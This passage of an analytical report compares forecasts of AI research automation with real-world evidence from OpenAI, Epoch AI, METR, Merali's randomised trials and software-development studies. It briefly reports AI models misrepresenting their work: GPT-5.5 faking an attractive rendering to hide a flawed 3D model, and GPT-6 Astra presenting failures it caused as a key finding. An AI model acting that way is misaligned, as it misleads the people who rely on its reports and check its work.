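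Changes in what researchers delegate could equally have hidden some of the progress. Researchers trust agents with harder work as the agents improve, and OpenAI reports that they increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length corrects for some of this, but one three-hour task can be much harder than another. For example, researchers might have delegated only routine three-hour tasks in March, with 23% success, but by October half of their three-hour tasks might have been difficult. If agents then completed 65% of the routine tasks and 27% of the difficult ones, the average would be 46%. That would be a rise of 23 percentage points overall, compared with 42 points on routine tasks.

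OpenAI's published rates are not enough to determine whether better agents or a different choice of work had the larger effect. Giving March's tasks to October's agents would separate the two effects.

Researchers may delegate so much despite the low success rates because checking a result usually takes less time than producing it. If a task would take a person three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, delegating saves time on average as long as the agent succeeds more than about 11% of the time, ignoring the cost of the agent. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. When a company can check work quickly, the 50% horizon may be more relevant than the 80% one, but even an 80% success rate may be too low when mistakes are serious or hard to spot.

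TechRadar also reports OpenAI's observation that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. In that case, the 20 minutes in the example would be too few. If checking and repair took 90 minutes per attempt, an agent would have to succeed half the time to break even.

Agents still played little part in deciding what to study. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text they produced in the September data. OpenAI's staff credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers on the main training run described developing ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Neither length group measures this kind of contribution, because a good idea has no obvious length and its value may become clear only months later.

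### Naam's case against benchmark forecasts

Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's tests greatly overstate how long a task AI can complete in real research, and that the error is growing. The forecasts convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, meaning the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate. By Naam's account, the 80% horizon doubles with roughly every five index points. Naam then compares these horizons with data from two companies.

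| Company | 80% horizon on internal tasks | Horizon estimated from the index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes (adjusted) | 33 times as long, or about 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 times as long, or about 6 hours |

Google DeepMind published its results when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. They cover only one period, so they cannot show a trend. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, and reports that AI is automating some parts of it while people remain involved.

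A large gap might be only a delay. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months, or eight years at one every 19 months. Naam accepts the arithmetic and points out that even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings, so the argument depends much more on the gap's growth than on its size.

By Epoch AI's measure, leading models have gained 14 points a year on the index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. At five points per doubling, these rates imply that horizons should have grown 3.1-fold to 3.8-fold from March to October. The 80% horizon from OpenAI's published percentages grew only 1.3-fold, so the gap widened by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, so if the index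 implies the same growth at 50%, the gap there widened by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. If both horizons are estimated with a shared slope, they each grew 4.1-fold and the gap narrowed slightly.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing is therefore well supported only if the slow growth at 80% is real. Naam's own estimates from June to October suggest that it is, but they cover only four or five months, and people's choice of tasks was changing throughout.

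An error in the rule of five points per doubling could also explain part of Naam's gap, since even a small error grows for models beyond METR's reliable range. That part of the gap would not be caused by the move from benchmarks to real research.

### Different clocks and an unreliable judge

Much of the 33-fold gap may come from measuring human time differently, since METR's contractors were far slower than the maintainers of the same code. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an experienced colleague would take, adjusting for a tenfold difference reduces the gap to 3.3-fold, less than two doublings. The September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, without specifying whether that person already knows OpenAI's systems.

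However, a fixed difference between clocks can't explain a growing gap. The gap would grow only if the ratio rose with task length, and in METR's small comparison the ratio was lower on the one longer task.

The classifier's mistakes could bias the estimate in either direction. An AI judge may be too generous. The Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, used both human and AI graders. Its team found that an AI judge's score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one case, GPT-5.5 faked an attractive picture of a building although its 3D model was flawed, and spotting this required opening and inspecting the 3D model.

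If OpenAI's classifier overestimated success to the same degree, the true success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in October would be 15 to 18%, not 46%. An error that large is unlikely, because OpenAI counts only tasks with an identifiable outcome, and a program that crashes is easier to detect than a poor design. The AI judge in the freelance test ranked the models correctly, however, so a classifier that overestimates success might still get the direction of progress right.

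Wrongly failing correct results matters most at high reliability. If the classifier fails one in ten correct results and never passes a bad one, an agent that always succeeds scores 90%, and a measured rate of 80% requires a true rate of 89%. Random errors in the estimated times also make the 80% horizon look shorter than it is. They put some easy tasks among the long ones and some hard tasks among the short ones, so success appears to fall less steeply with length.

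Naam adjusts for flawed requests and tools, and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions much. This seems right about the existence of a gap, since no plausible correction closes the distance between 16 minutes and 9 hours unless differences in how human time was measured account for most of it.

### The AI 2027 scenario

Naam makes a similar comparison with AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI automates programming and then AI research. In the original forecast for the scenario's fast version, AI can by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 it can complete tasks that take them more than a year. Naam estimates that the task lengths in the original scenario are more than 100 times the real ones inside OpenAI and Google.

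The scenario's task lengths are on METR's scale, and Naam acknowledges that its creators warned of a possible gap between benchmark time and real time. The forecast was much more accurate on that scale, at least at first. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's posts noted that the scenario's curve reached 4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of that year. GPT-5 was then at 25 minutes, and the commenter couldn't see how any model would reach eight times that in 2025. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026. The forecast was therefore a few months early on the benchmark but far too high for real research tasks.

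Its creators have since revised their forecast twice. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* reports that by January 2026 they expected fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. In November they shortened their forecast again after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes this update and several others.

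Zvi reaches the opposite conclusion from Naam in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) Zvi says the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The analysis does not establish how much of the acceleration came from AI.

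Both conclusions can be right, because they concern different quantities. A company can speed up its research considerably with agents that fail half the time, if it runs many of them and checks their work. By October, the agents at OpenAI were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. This is an increase in inference compute. The median researcher's use rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at OpenAI's customer prices. Most of the added compute may have gone to additional tasks, but some probably gave agents more attempts at the same task, so OpenAI's trend can't be attributed to training compute alone.

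In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) is less confident about the future than the criticism might suggest. Naam expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with nearly any other technology and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

OpenAI's figures cover work that researchers chose to delegate, and an AI judged the results. Epoch AI avoided both problems by choosing the tasks itself and having people grade the results. In its first full round, in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its regular work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

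*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives each task a rubric, which lists the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A model's score is the share of these requirements it meets. At 100%, Epoch AI would be happy to let the model do the task alone. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of their results.

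In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a test of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal at the top of Epoch AI's index. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

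A rubric score can rise a long way before a model does any task acceptably. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65%, the model meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 82% the figure is 14%, and at 95% it is 60%. Real requirements aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models meet the easier ones first. The example still shows how a 17-point lead can make no difference to the number of tasks a company can automate, and why that number might later rise quickly.

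Epoch AI's choice of tasks also helps keep the count at zero. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that work. If Epoch AI removes tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. A forecaster should therefore follow the scores on a fixed set of tasks and count removed tasks as successes.

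The models' failures were mostly errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear. In the November round, they tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason for caution about AI judges.

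The index predicted the ranking well in October but poorly in November. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were within two points of each other on the index and had equal scores on Epoch AI's work. A month later, models that were similarly close on the index scored 17 points apart. The tests include only about a dozen tasks, so a few of them could account for much of this difference.

A more systematic explanation is that the overall index averages over abilities that differ between developers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 on a mathematics version of the index. On a software version, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Two models can therefore tie overall while one is better at the work a particular employer needs.

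The ranking changes again on other professional work. The research firm SemiAnalysis tests models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. Epoch AI's result favors Fable 5.2 instead, so a forecast of either model's usefulness needs some measurement of the work it will do.

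## Professionals assisted by models of different training compute

In most paid work that uses AI, a person decides what to ask the model, checks the answer and often changes it, so that person is part of the environment. The outcomes that matter are how long the work takes, how good it is and what it earns. A success rate for agents working alone doesn't measure these. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two randomised trials that relate these outcomes to training compute.

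### Three hundred translators

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators to work from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated six short texts, for a total of 1,800 tasks. They did the first text without AI so that Merali could measure their skill. For the other five, Merali randomly gave each translator one of 13 language models or no AI. The models' training compute spanned just over two orders of magnitude. Three experienced translators graded every translation out of 7, and participants earned $10 for the set plus $2 for each translation with an average grade of at least 6.

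Access to any model cut the average time per text from 601 to 414 seconds. Among translators with AI, ten times the training compute had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect of ten times the compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text | 12.3% less | 5 to 20% |
| Grade | 0.25 points higher | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | 16.1% more | 4 to 28% |

The intervals are based on the standard errors in the paper's appendix, which seem to have been calculated as if each text were an independent result. Each translator did five texts with the same model, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Fitting to the logarithm of time gives an estimated time saving of 9% instead of 12%.

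Slower translators gained much more from compute. Those who took longer than the median on the first text saved about 90 seconds per text for each tenfold increase in compute, while the faster half saved about 21 seconds, which is not clearly different from zero. Merali reports these savings as 21.1% and 4.9%. Both percentages appear to be relative to the same average time, so the proportional gap is probably smaller. Still, the benefit of compute seems to depend on who uses the model. In the level-and-slope formula, this dependence is an interaction between compute and the user's skill.

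### Consultants, data analysts and managers

Merali's second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The nine tasks, three for each profession, took 26 minutes on average. One task for data analysts was to decide which of four checkout pages a shop should use, and one for managers was to choose a steel supplier. Participants earned $15 per task and another $15 if expert graders gave the result at least 5 out of 7. The 13 models ranged from Llama-2 to GPT-5, according to Merali's summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*.

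Merali's experiment directly tests whether the slope differs across environments. Merali assigned the models at random, so differences in results come from the models and not from better workers choosing better models. Each kind of work has its own slope against training compute, and the difference between two slopes is the interaction coefficient d. Most of the comparisons in earlier sections had to use release dates instead of training compute. Randomisation doesn't separate compute from a model's other properties, though. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and better tuned, which may account for some of the measured slope.

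The second trial's main weakness is its imprecise estimate. Ten times the compute cut the time per task by about 6%, but the 95% interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more. The 9% reduction for translators is well inside that range. There is therefore no sign in the two trials that the slopes differ, but a large difference could easily have gone undetected. Merali had registered a plan for sixteen models and five professions, including solicitors and software engineers, which would have allowed more comparisons than the three professions in the paper.

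### Tasks that need tools and several steps

Merali also divided the nine tasks into analytical ones, which needed only analysis and writing, and agentic ones, which needed tools and several steps. The agentic tasks included making a project chart in a spreadsheet and finding figures in reports of over 100 pages. Access to any model raised total earnings by $1.58 per minute on the analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on the agentic ones. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

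That is a difference in level. For the slope, the answer depends on which regression one reads:

| Time saved | Analysis and writing | Tools and several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Per year of later release date | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| The same, adjusted for workers' background | 10% | 10% |
| Per tenfold increase in compute | 5% | 7% |
| The same, adjusted for workers' background | 1% | 7% |

Merali emphasises the first row and suggests that agentic work may have more persistent bottlenecks. But the gap nearly disappears after adjustment for age, ability, experience with AI and similar factors, and the slope against compute is slightly steeper for agentic tasks. None of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. The two compute slopes could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction, which is several times the effect. The trial is decent evidence that people gained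 less from AI on agentic tasks, but it provides almost no evidence on whether more training compute helps less with those tasks.

Participants also used the models through a plain chat window with no tools. Someone making a chart had to copy text back and forth by hand, regardless of what the model could have done with direct access to a spreadsheet.

### How much of the gain comes from compute

Professionals took about 8% less time per task for each year later that their model was released. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period. At a 6% time saving per tenfold increase in compute, that growth accounts for a saving of 4.8% a year. Merali attributes the rest to better algorithms and arrives at a split of 56% for compute and 44% for algorithms.

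This split is much less certain than it looks because the compute slope is not statistically different from zero (p ≈ 0.31). The data are consistent with compute accounting for none of the gain or all of it. The two regressions also cover different workers. The compute regression includes only those with AI, while the release-date regression adds the control group and treats it as having a model from November 2022. The yearly saving therefore combines the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having any model, so some of the 44% may not come from algorithms.

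### Better models, unchanged grades

On the analytical tasks, Merali also had experts grade answers that the models wrote alone. A tenfold increase in training compute raised these grades by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, and their average with AI did not rise with compute. They improved on the drafts of weak models, but the work they handed in with the strongest models was worse than what those models produced alone.

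The estimates are noisy, but the two slopes differ by more than chance would easily explain. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* acknowledges that the trial doesn't show why, and suggests as one possibility that people stop once the work seems good enough. That doesn't fit the incentives very well, because the average of 4.3 was below the 5 needed for the bonus, and someone who pasted in the best model's answer unchanged would probably have doubled their pay. Perhaps participants couldn't tell how good the model's answer was.

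The translators' grades did rise with the model's training compute, so people don't always limit the quality of the result. A translator can compare a draft with the original sentence by sentence, which might make good drafts easier to recognise.

### The arithmetic of unassisted steps

Even when people use a model perfectly, it may help with only part of the job. Suppose a consultant's report takes 10 hours, 6 for drafting and 4 for client meetings, and each tenfold increase in training compute doubles drafting speed. A second report also takes 10 hours, but 9 of them are drafting.

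| Training compute, relative to the first model | Speed of drafting | Report with 4 hours of meetings | Report with 1 hour of meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 10 | 2 | 7 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 100 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 8 | 4.8 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 hours | 1 hour |

The model is equally good at drafting both reports and improves at the same steady rate on each. But the first tenfold increase in training compute saves 30% of the time on the first report and 45% on the second, and the savings shrink with every further increase. A researcher who measured only total hours would find a negative interaction between compute and the setting, and might conclude that the model is worse at drafting the first kind of report.

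In general, if a share s of the original time goes into steps that the model makes k times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

As k grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − s). With s = 0.6, the job can never become more than 2.5 times as fast.

The same arithmetic reduces Merali's forecast of the gain in US output over a decade from 20% to about 7%. Merali multiplies the share of work exposed to AI (19.9%) by labour's share of costs (57%) and by a projected productivity gain on that work (175%). But exposed labour is only 11.3% of all costs. If the mix of work stays fixed, as Merali assumes, doing all of it for free would multiply output by at most 1/(1 − 0.113), a gain of about 13%. Merali should have used the cost saving, which can't exceed 100%, instead of the productivity gain. A productivity gain of 175% is a cost saving of 64%, which gives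 the lower forecast. The real gain could be larger if the economy shifted towards the work that had become cheaper.

### From code to released software

Software is a good place to look for this effect because programmers leave a record of every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and added up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

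| Stage | Output, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, which Demirer and colleagues measure by commits, is up by as much as 180%, but releases are up by 30%. Lines of code are a poor measure because AI tools tend to write wordy code, but the gains keep shrinking through the later stages, where wordiness matters little. By the formula above, if coding took up 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast would make a whole release 1.3 times as fast. That share seems plausible for software that people also have to design, review and test.

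Demirer and colleagues fitted a more detailed model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. A value well below 1 means that more code is of little use without more human effort. In the fitted model, the 228% increase in code from autocomplete raises releases by 9%, close to the 10% they observed, and an unlimited amount of code would raise releases by only 9.5%. Under this model, a forecast that better autocomplete would lead to much more software would have been wrong, however good autocomplete became.

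Agents did better than the model predicts from their effect on code alone, probably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. The limit therefore moves as AI takes on more stages of the work.

The 30% figure should be treated with caution. The three generations of tools had different users, so no single group of developers went through the whole increase. The data cover public projects and leave out most company software. Developers may also adopt a tool when they are about to be busy anyway. Even those who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, had 23% more commits in the long run. Demirer and colleagues could not isolate the effect of fully autonomous agents on releases, so the total leaves it out.

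Releasing more software may not lead to more use. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, stayed about the same. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

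### A company that doubled its pull requests

A company can also remove some of the human steps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief had told them to use AI to double their output within a year, with merged pull requests as the official measure. Pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

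Some of that rise came from changes across the firm. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46, and two stricter methods gave only about 1.15. But the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

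Review became the bottleneck as the load on each reviewer doubled, and the firm coped by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. But the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would not capture security holes or code that is hard to maintain.

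This result is compatible with the 30% rise in releases. A pull request is a middle stage, where Demirer and colleagues also found a large gain, and He and colleagues had no data on what the firm released or sold.

The gain also depended on the age of the repository (a collection of code). AI raised output by 44% in repositories the firm had created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect was not clearly different from zero. These figures again compare levels of gain. He and colleagues couldn't estimate how output responds to better models, because use of the tools was rising steeply throughout. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, a month without a model launch, they found one as large as those at the real launches. Demirer and colleagues found a clearer sign of a response among a group of early adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose commits rose sharply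 after a stronger model came out in November 2025.

### Weak models and limiting settings

A small gain in the older code could mean that the models interpret it poorly, or that they interpret it well but every change has to wait for a week of testing. More training compute should help in the first case. In the second, it will do little until someone changes how the work is organised, and then output might jump without any new model.

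The most useful evidence on whether the models or the setting limited the gains comes from testing the models alone, on the same tasks and with the same graders. Merali did this for the analytical tasks. The models' own answers improved with compute but the assisted answers did not, which suggests that the setting was the limit. Merali did not test the models alone on the agentic tasks, so the smaller gains there could come from weak models or from the chat window. Giving some participants the same models with access to a spreadsheet would help to separate the two explanations.

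Researchers could also simulate a near-perfect model by giving some workers an expert's finished answer, presented as AI output, and measuring how much the final result improves. If it barely improves, no amount of training compute will help much in that setting. A large improvement would mean that better models could still improve the outcome. For the older repositories, researchers could give developers correct code changes and measure how long the changes take to go live.

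Timing each step separately takes less work. In the example of the two reports, drafting time would keep halving while the hours of meetings stayed the same. Total hours would not show this difference. If drafting itself stopped getting faster, the model would be the more likely cause.

The distinction isn't always sharp, since people may do a step themselves only because current models do it badly. Code review was such a step at He and colleagues' firm until the firm handed much of it to AI. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether a better model could take over each remaining step. A better coding model could probably take over code review, but it wouldn't give people more time to use new apps.

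## Predicting success from what an environment demands

The forecasts so far take a trend from one environment and assume that it carries over to another. An alternative is to measure an environment's demands and a system's abilities on the same scales, then predict success by comparing them. This method might have predicted that Claude Fable 5.2 would beat GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work, although the two were roughly equal on Epoch's index.

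### The Rasch model

The simplest model of this kind comes from educational testing. The Rasch model gives each test-taker one ability and each question one difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

logit P = ability − difficulty

When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The table applies this to two invented AI systems.

| Difficulty of the task | System with ability 1 | System with ability 2 |
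|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 12% | 27% |

Researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties from a record of which systems succeeded on which tasks, by finding the values that make this record most likely. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for Elo scores.

A forecaster can then estimate a system's ability on tasks that take few resources to run and predict its success on a more demanding one, if that task's difficulty is already known. But the model assumes part of the answer to whether forecasts transfer between environments. If ten times the training compute adds 1 to a system's ability, it adds 1 to the logit of its success probability in every environment, so a harder environment can lower the logit but can't change how much it rises with compute.

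### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Within software, a single ability score per AI system works well. Nguyen and Fithian fitted an extended Rasch model to METR's results for 26 systems on 228 tasks. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect match). The match was closer than for the improved horizons that the same model produced.

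METR's chart therefore measures ability on METR's tasks very well, but the hours on its axis are less reliable because of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Human time still predicts difficulty well over the full range. Nguyen and Fithian warn that this may not hold for tasks longer than the current maximum of 30 hours, and they cite an April 2026 study that found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of paid work.

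Even in software, the time a task takes humans leaves out much of what determines whether an AI system succeeds. Each system attempted most tasks several times. If human time captured everything relevant about a task, a system's attempts at it would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%. Part of the gap comes from tasks that are harder or easier for every system than human time predicts. The rest comes from particular systems doing better or worse on particular tasks, which a single difficulty score can't capture.

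### Combining several abilities

The natural way to extend the Rasch model is to give each system several abilities and each task a matching set of demands. Suppose a system has an ability of 5 in knowledge and 2 in reasoning, and a task demands 2 in knowledge and 4 in reasoning. The system exceeds the knowledge demand by 3, which taken alone gives a 95% chance of success, and falls short of the reasoning demand by 2, which taken alone gives 12%. The Rasch model would predict 62% if it used only the average ability of 3.5 and the average difficulty of 3.

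How to combine the 95% and the 12% depends on whether a strength can make up for a weakness. A lawyer who knows thousands of cases may find a precedent instead of reasoning from scratch, but no amount of legal knowledge helps with a contract in a language the lawyer can't read. One formula covers both possibilities:

P = [(p₁^r + p₂^r + … + p_n^r) / n]^(1/r)

Each p is the probability of success predicted from one ability, and r sets how much strong abilities compensate for weak ones. With r = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 54%. As r approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, 34%, and for very negative r it approaches the lowest p, 12%.

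### Eighteen demand scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) builds such profiles for 15 language models and defines 18 demand scales. Eleven scales cover thinking skills such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is, since a model may have seen common ones in training, and its volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. The paper separately rates how hard the answer is to guess.

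A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic, on a scale from 0 to 5+. Each step represents roughly a tenfold change. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain in the supplement to the *Nature* version that a group of about 1,000 people would very probably include someone who can answer a level-3 question.

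GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly, excluding questions that demand more on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If the test contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, the score would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. Unlike a benchmark score, an ability is meant to be independent of the mix of questions, which is its main advantage for forecasting.

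Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each language model to predict from the demand ratings whether it would answer a question correctly. They paired questions the language model got right with questions it got wrong, and measured how often the prediction was higher for the one it got right. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table gives averages across the 15 language models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

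| Basis for prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demand ratings and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the questions' text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average word meanings in the question | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Unusualness, volume and guessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Predictions from demand ratings were no more accurate than the trained language model's on familiar tasks, but they lost less accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Their probabilities were also closer to actual success rates, differing by about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the trained language model. A single rating of overall difficulty was a much worse predictor than the full set of demand ratings, scoring 0.73 on familiar tasks.

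Prediction accuracy fell more for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1 (from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks), than for GPT-4o (from 0.88 to 0.83). Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops mostly to gaps in their data, including a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. This seriously limits the method's use for forecasting, which mainly concerns models stronger than any in the data. The new benchmarks also consisted of written questions, so they differed from the familiar tasks much less than office work differs from an exam.

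The bottom row of the table shows that a good part of the accuracy comes from features that have little to do with thinking skills. The formula for combining abilities, which needs no training on past results, scored highest at r = 0.25, with 0.76. At that value of r, the formula falls between an ordinary average and a geometric mean, so strengths only partly compensated for weaknesses.

### Ability profiles for jobs

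In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues extended this approach to paid work. They profiled six AI systems on a different set of 18 abilities, including memory, planning, spatial understanding and communication. They asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important each ability was for their work, and combined the profiles and ratings into suitability scores. AI performance varied more across abilities than across model families, and the jobs relied on much the same core abilities.

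Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that how important an ability is to a job differs from how much of it the job demands. A waiter and an air traffic controller might both rank working memory first, although the controller needs far more of it. The researchers would have preferred to rate individual work tasks on the demand scales, but this would take too much of employees' time, and most jobs have no collection of recorded tasks for an AI to rate.

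Their scores therefore can't be converted into a probability of success. They are meant for choosing which tasks to try in a pilot, and a rough ranking may be enough for that. But if most jobs depend on the same abilities, the differences that matter for AI may be in the level of each ability required, which the employees didn't rate.

### Varying the number of steps

A researcher can also vary one demand directly, as Wang, Bai and colleagues did with task length in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026). They defined length as the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need, which is eight for finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200. They then built longer versions of tasks in four domains (websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot) and collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

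In each domain, success stayed steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came almost immediately for websites and the robot, and later for operating systems and databases. As tasks grew longer, bad plans and forgotten instructions accounted for more of the failures. One agent filtered a shop's listings for new products and, many pages later, put a refurbished one in the cart.

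The differences between domains may come partly from how the tasks were lengthened. Wang and colleagues recommend inserting extra steps for operating systems and databases, and joining whole tasks together for websites and robots. Inserting steps may add only one or two permission checks per level, while joining three eight-step shopping tasks gives at least 24 steps. The domains with early failures are the ones where each level adds the most steps, so comparing domains by number of steps would be fairer than comparing them by level.

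A sharp drop in success on longer tasks doesn't have to mean that something new goes wrong in them. At 97% success per step, with no recovery from errors, an agent completes 78% of 8-step tasks, 48% of 24-step tasks and 23% of 48-step tasks. To check for a new problem, researchers could calculate the success rate per step (the overall rate to the power of 1 divided by the number of steps) and see whether it falls as tasks get longer.

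Wang and colleagues also found that the gap between models narrowed after the drop in three of the domains. It may not have narrowed on the logit scale, where the gap between 80% and 50% is about the same as the gap between 4% and 1%. They conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to fix these failures. Their experiment didn't vary training compute, so it can't establish this, and the best score on OSWorld 2.0's long computer jobs doubled between June and September 2026.

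### Difficulty that comes from the organisation

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the company Mercor and Copenhagen Business School, separates a task's technical difficulty, such as its length, from the difficulty that the surrounding organisation adds. Technical difficulty is what remains when a worker already has a clear objective, the necessary information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty arises when the worker has to get these from other people or activities.

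The main example is a human resources employee who must work out the official start dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, some information may be confidential, and because the deadline is close, it matters whom the employee asks first. By contrast, an engineering problem with a complete specification is technically hard but organisationally simple.

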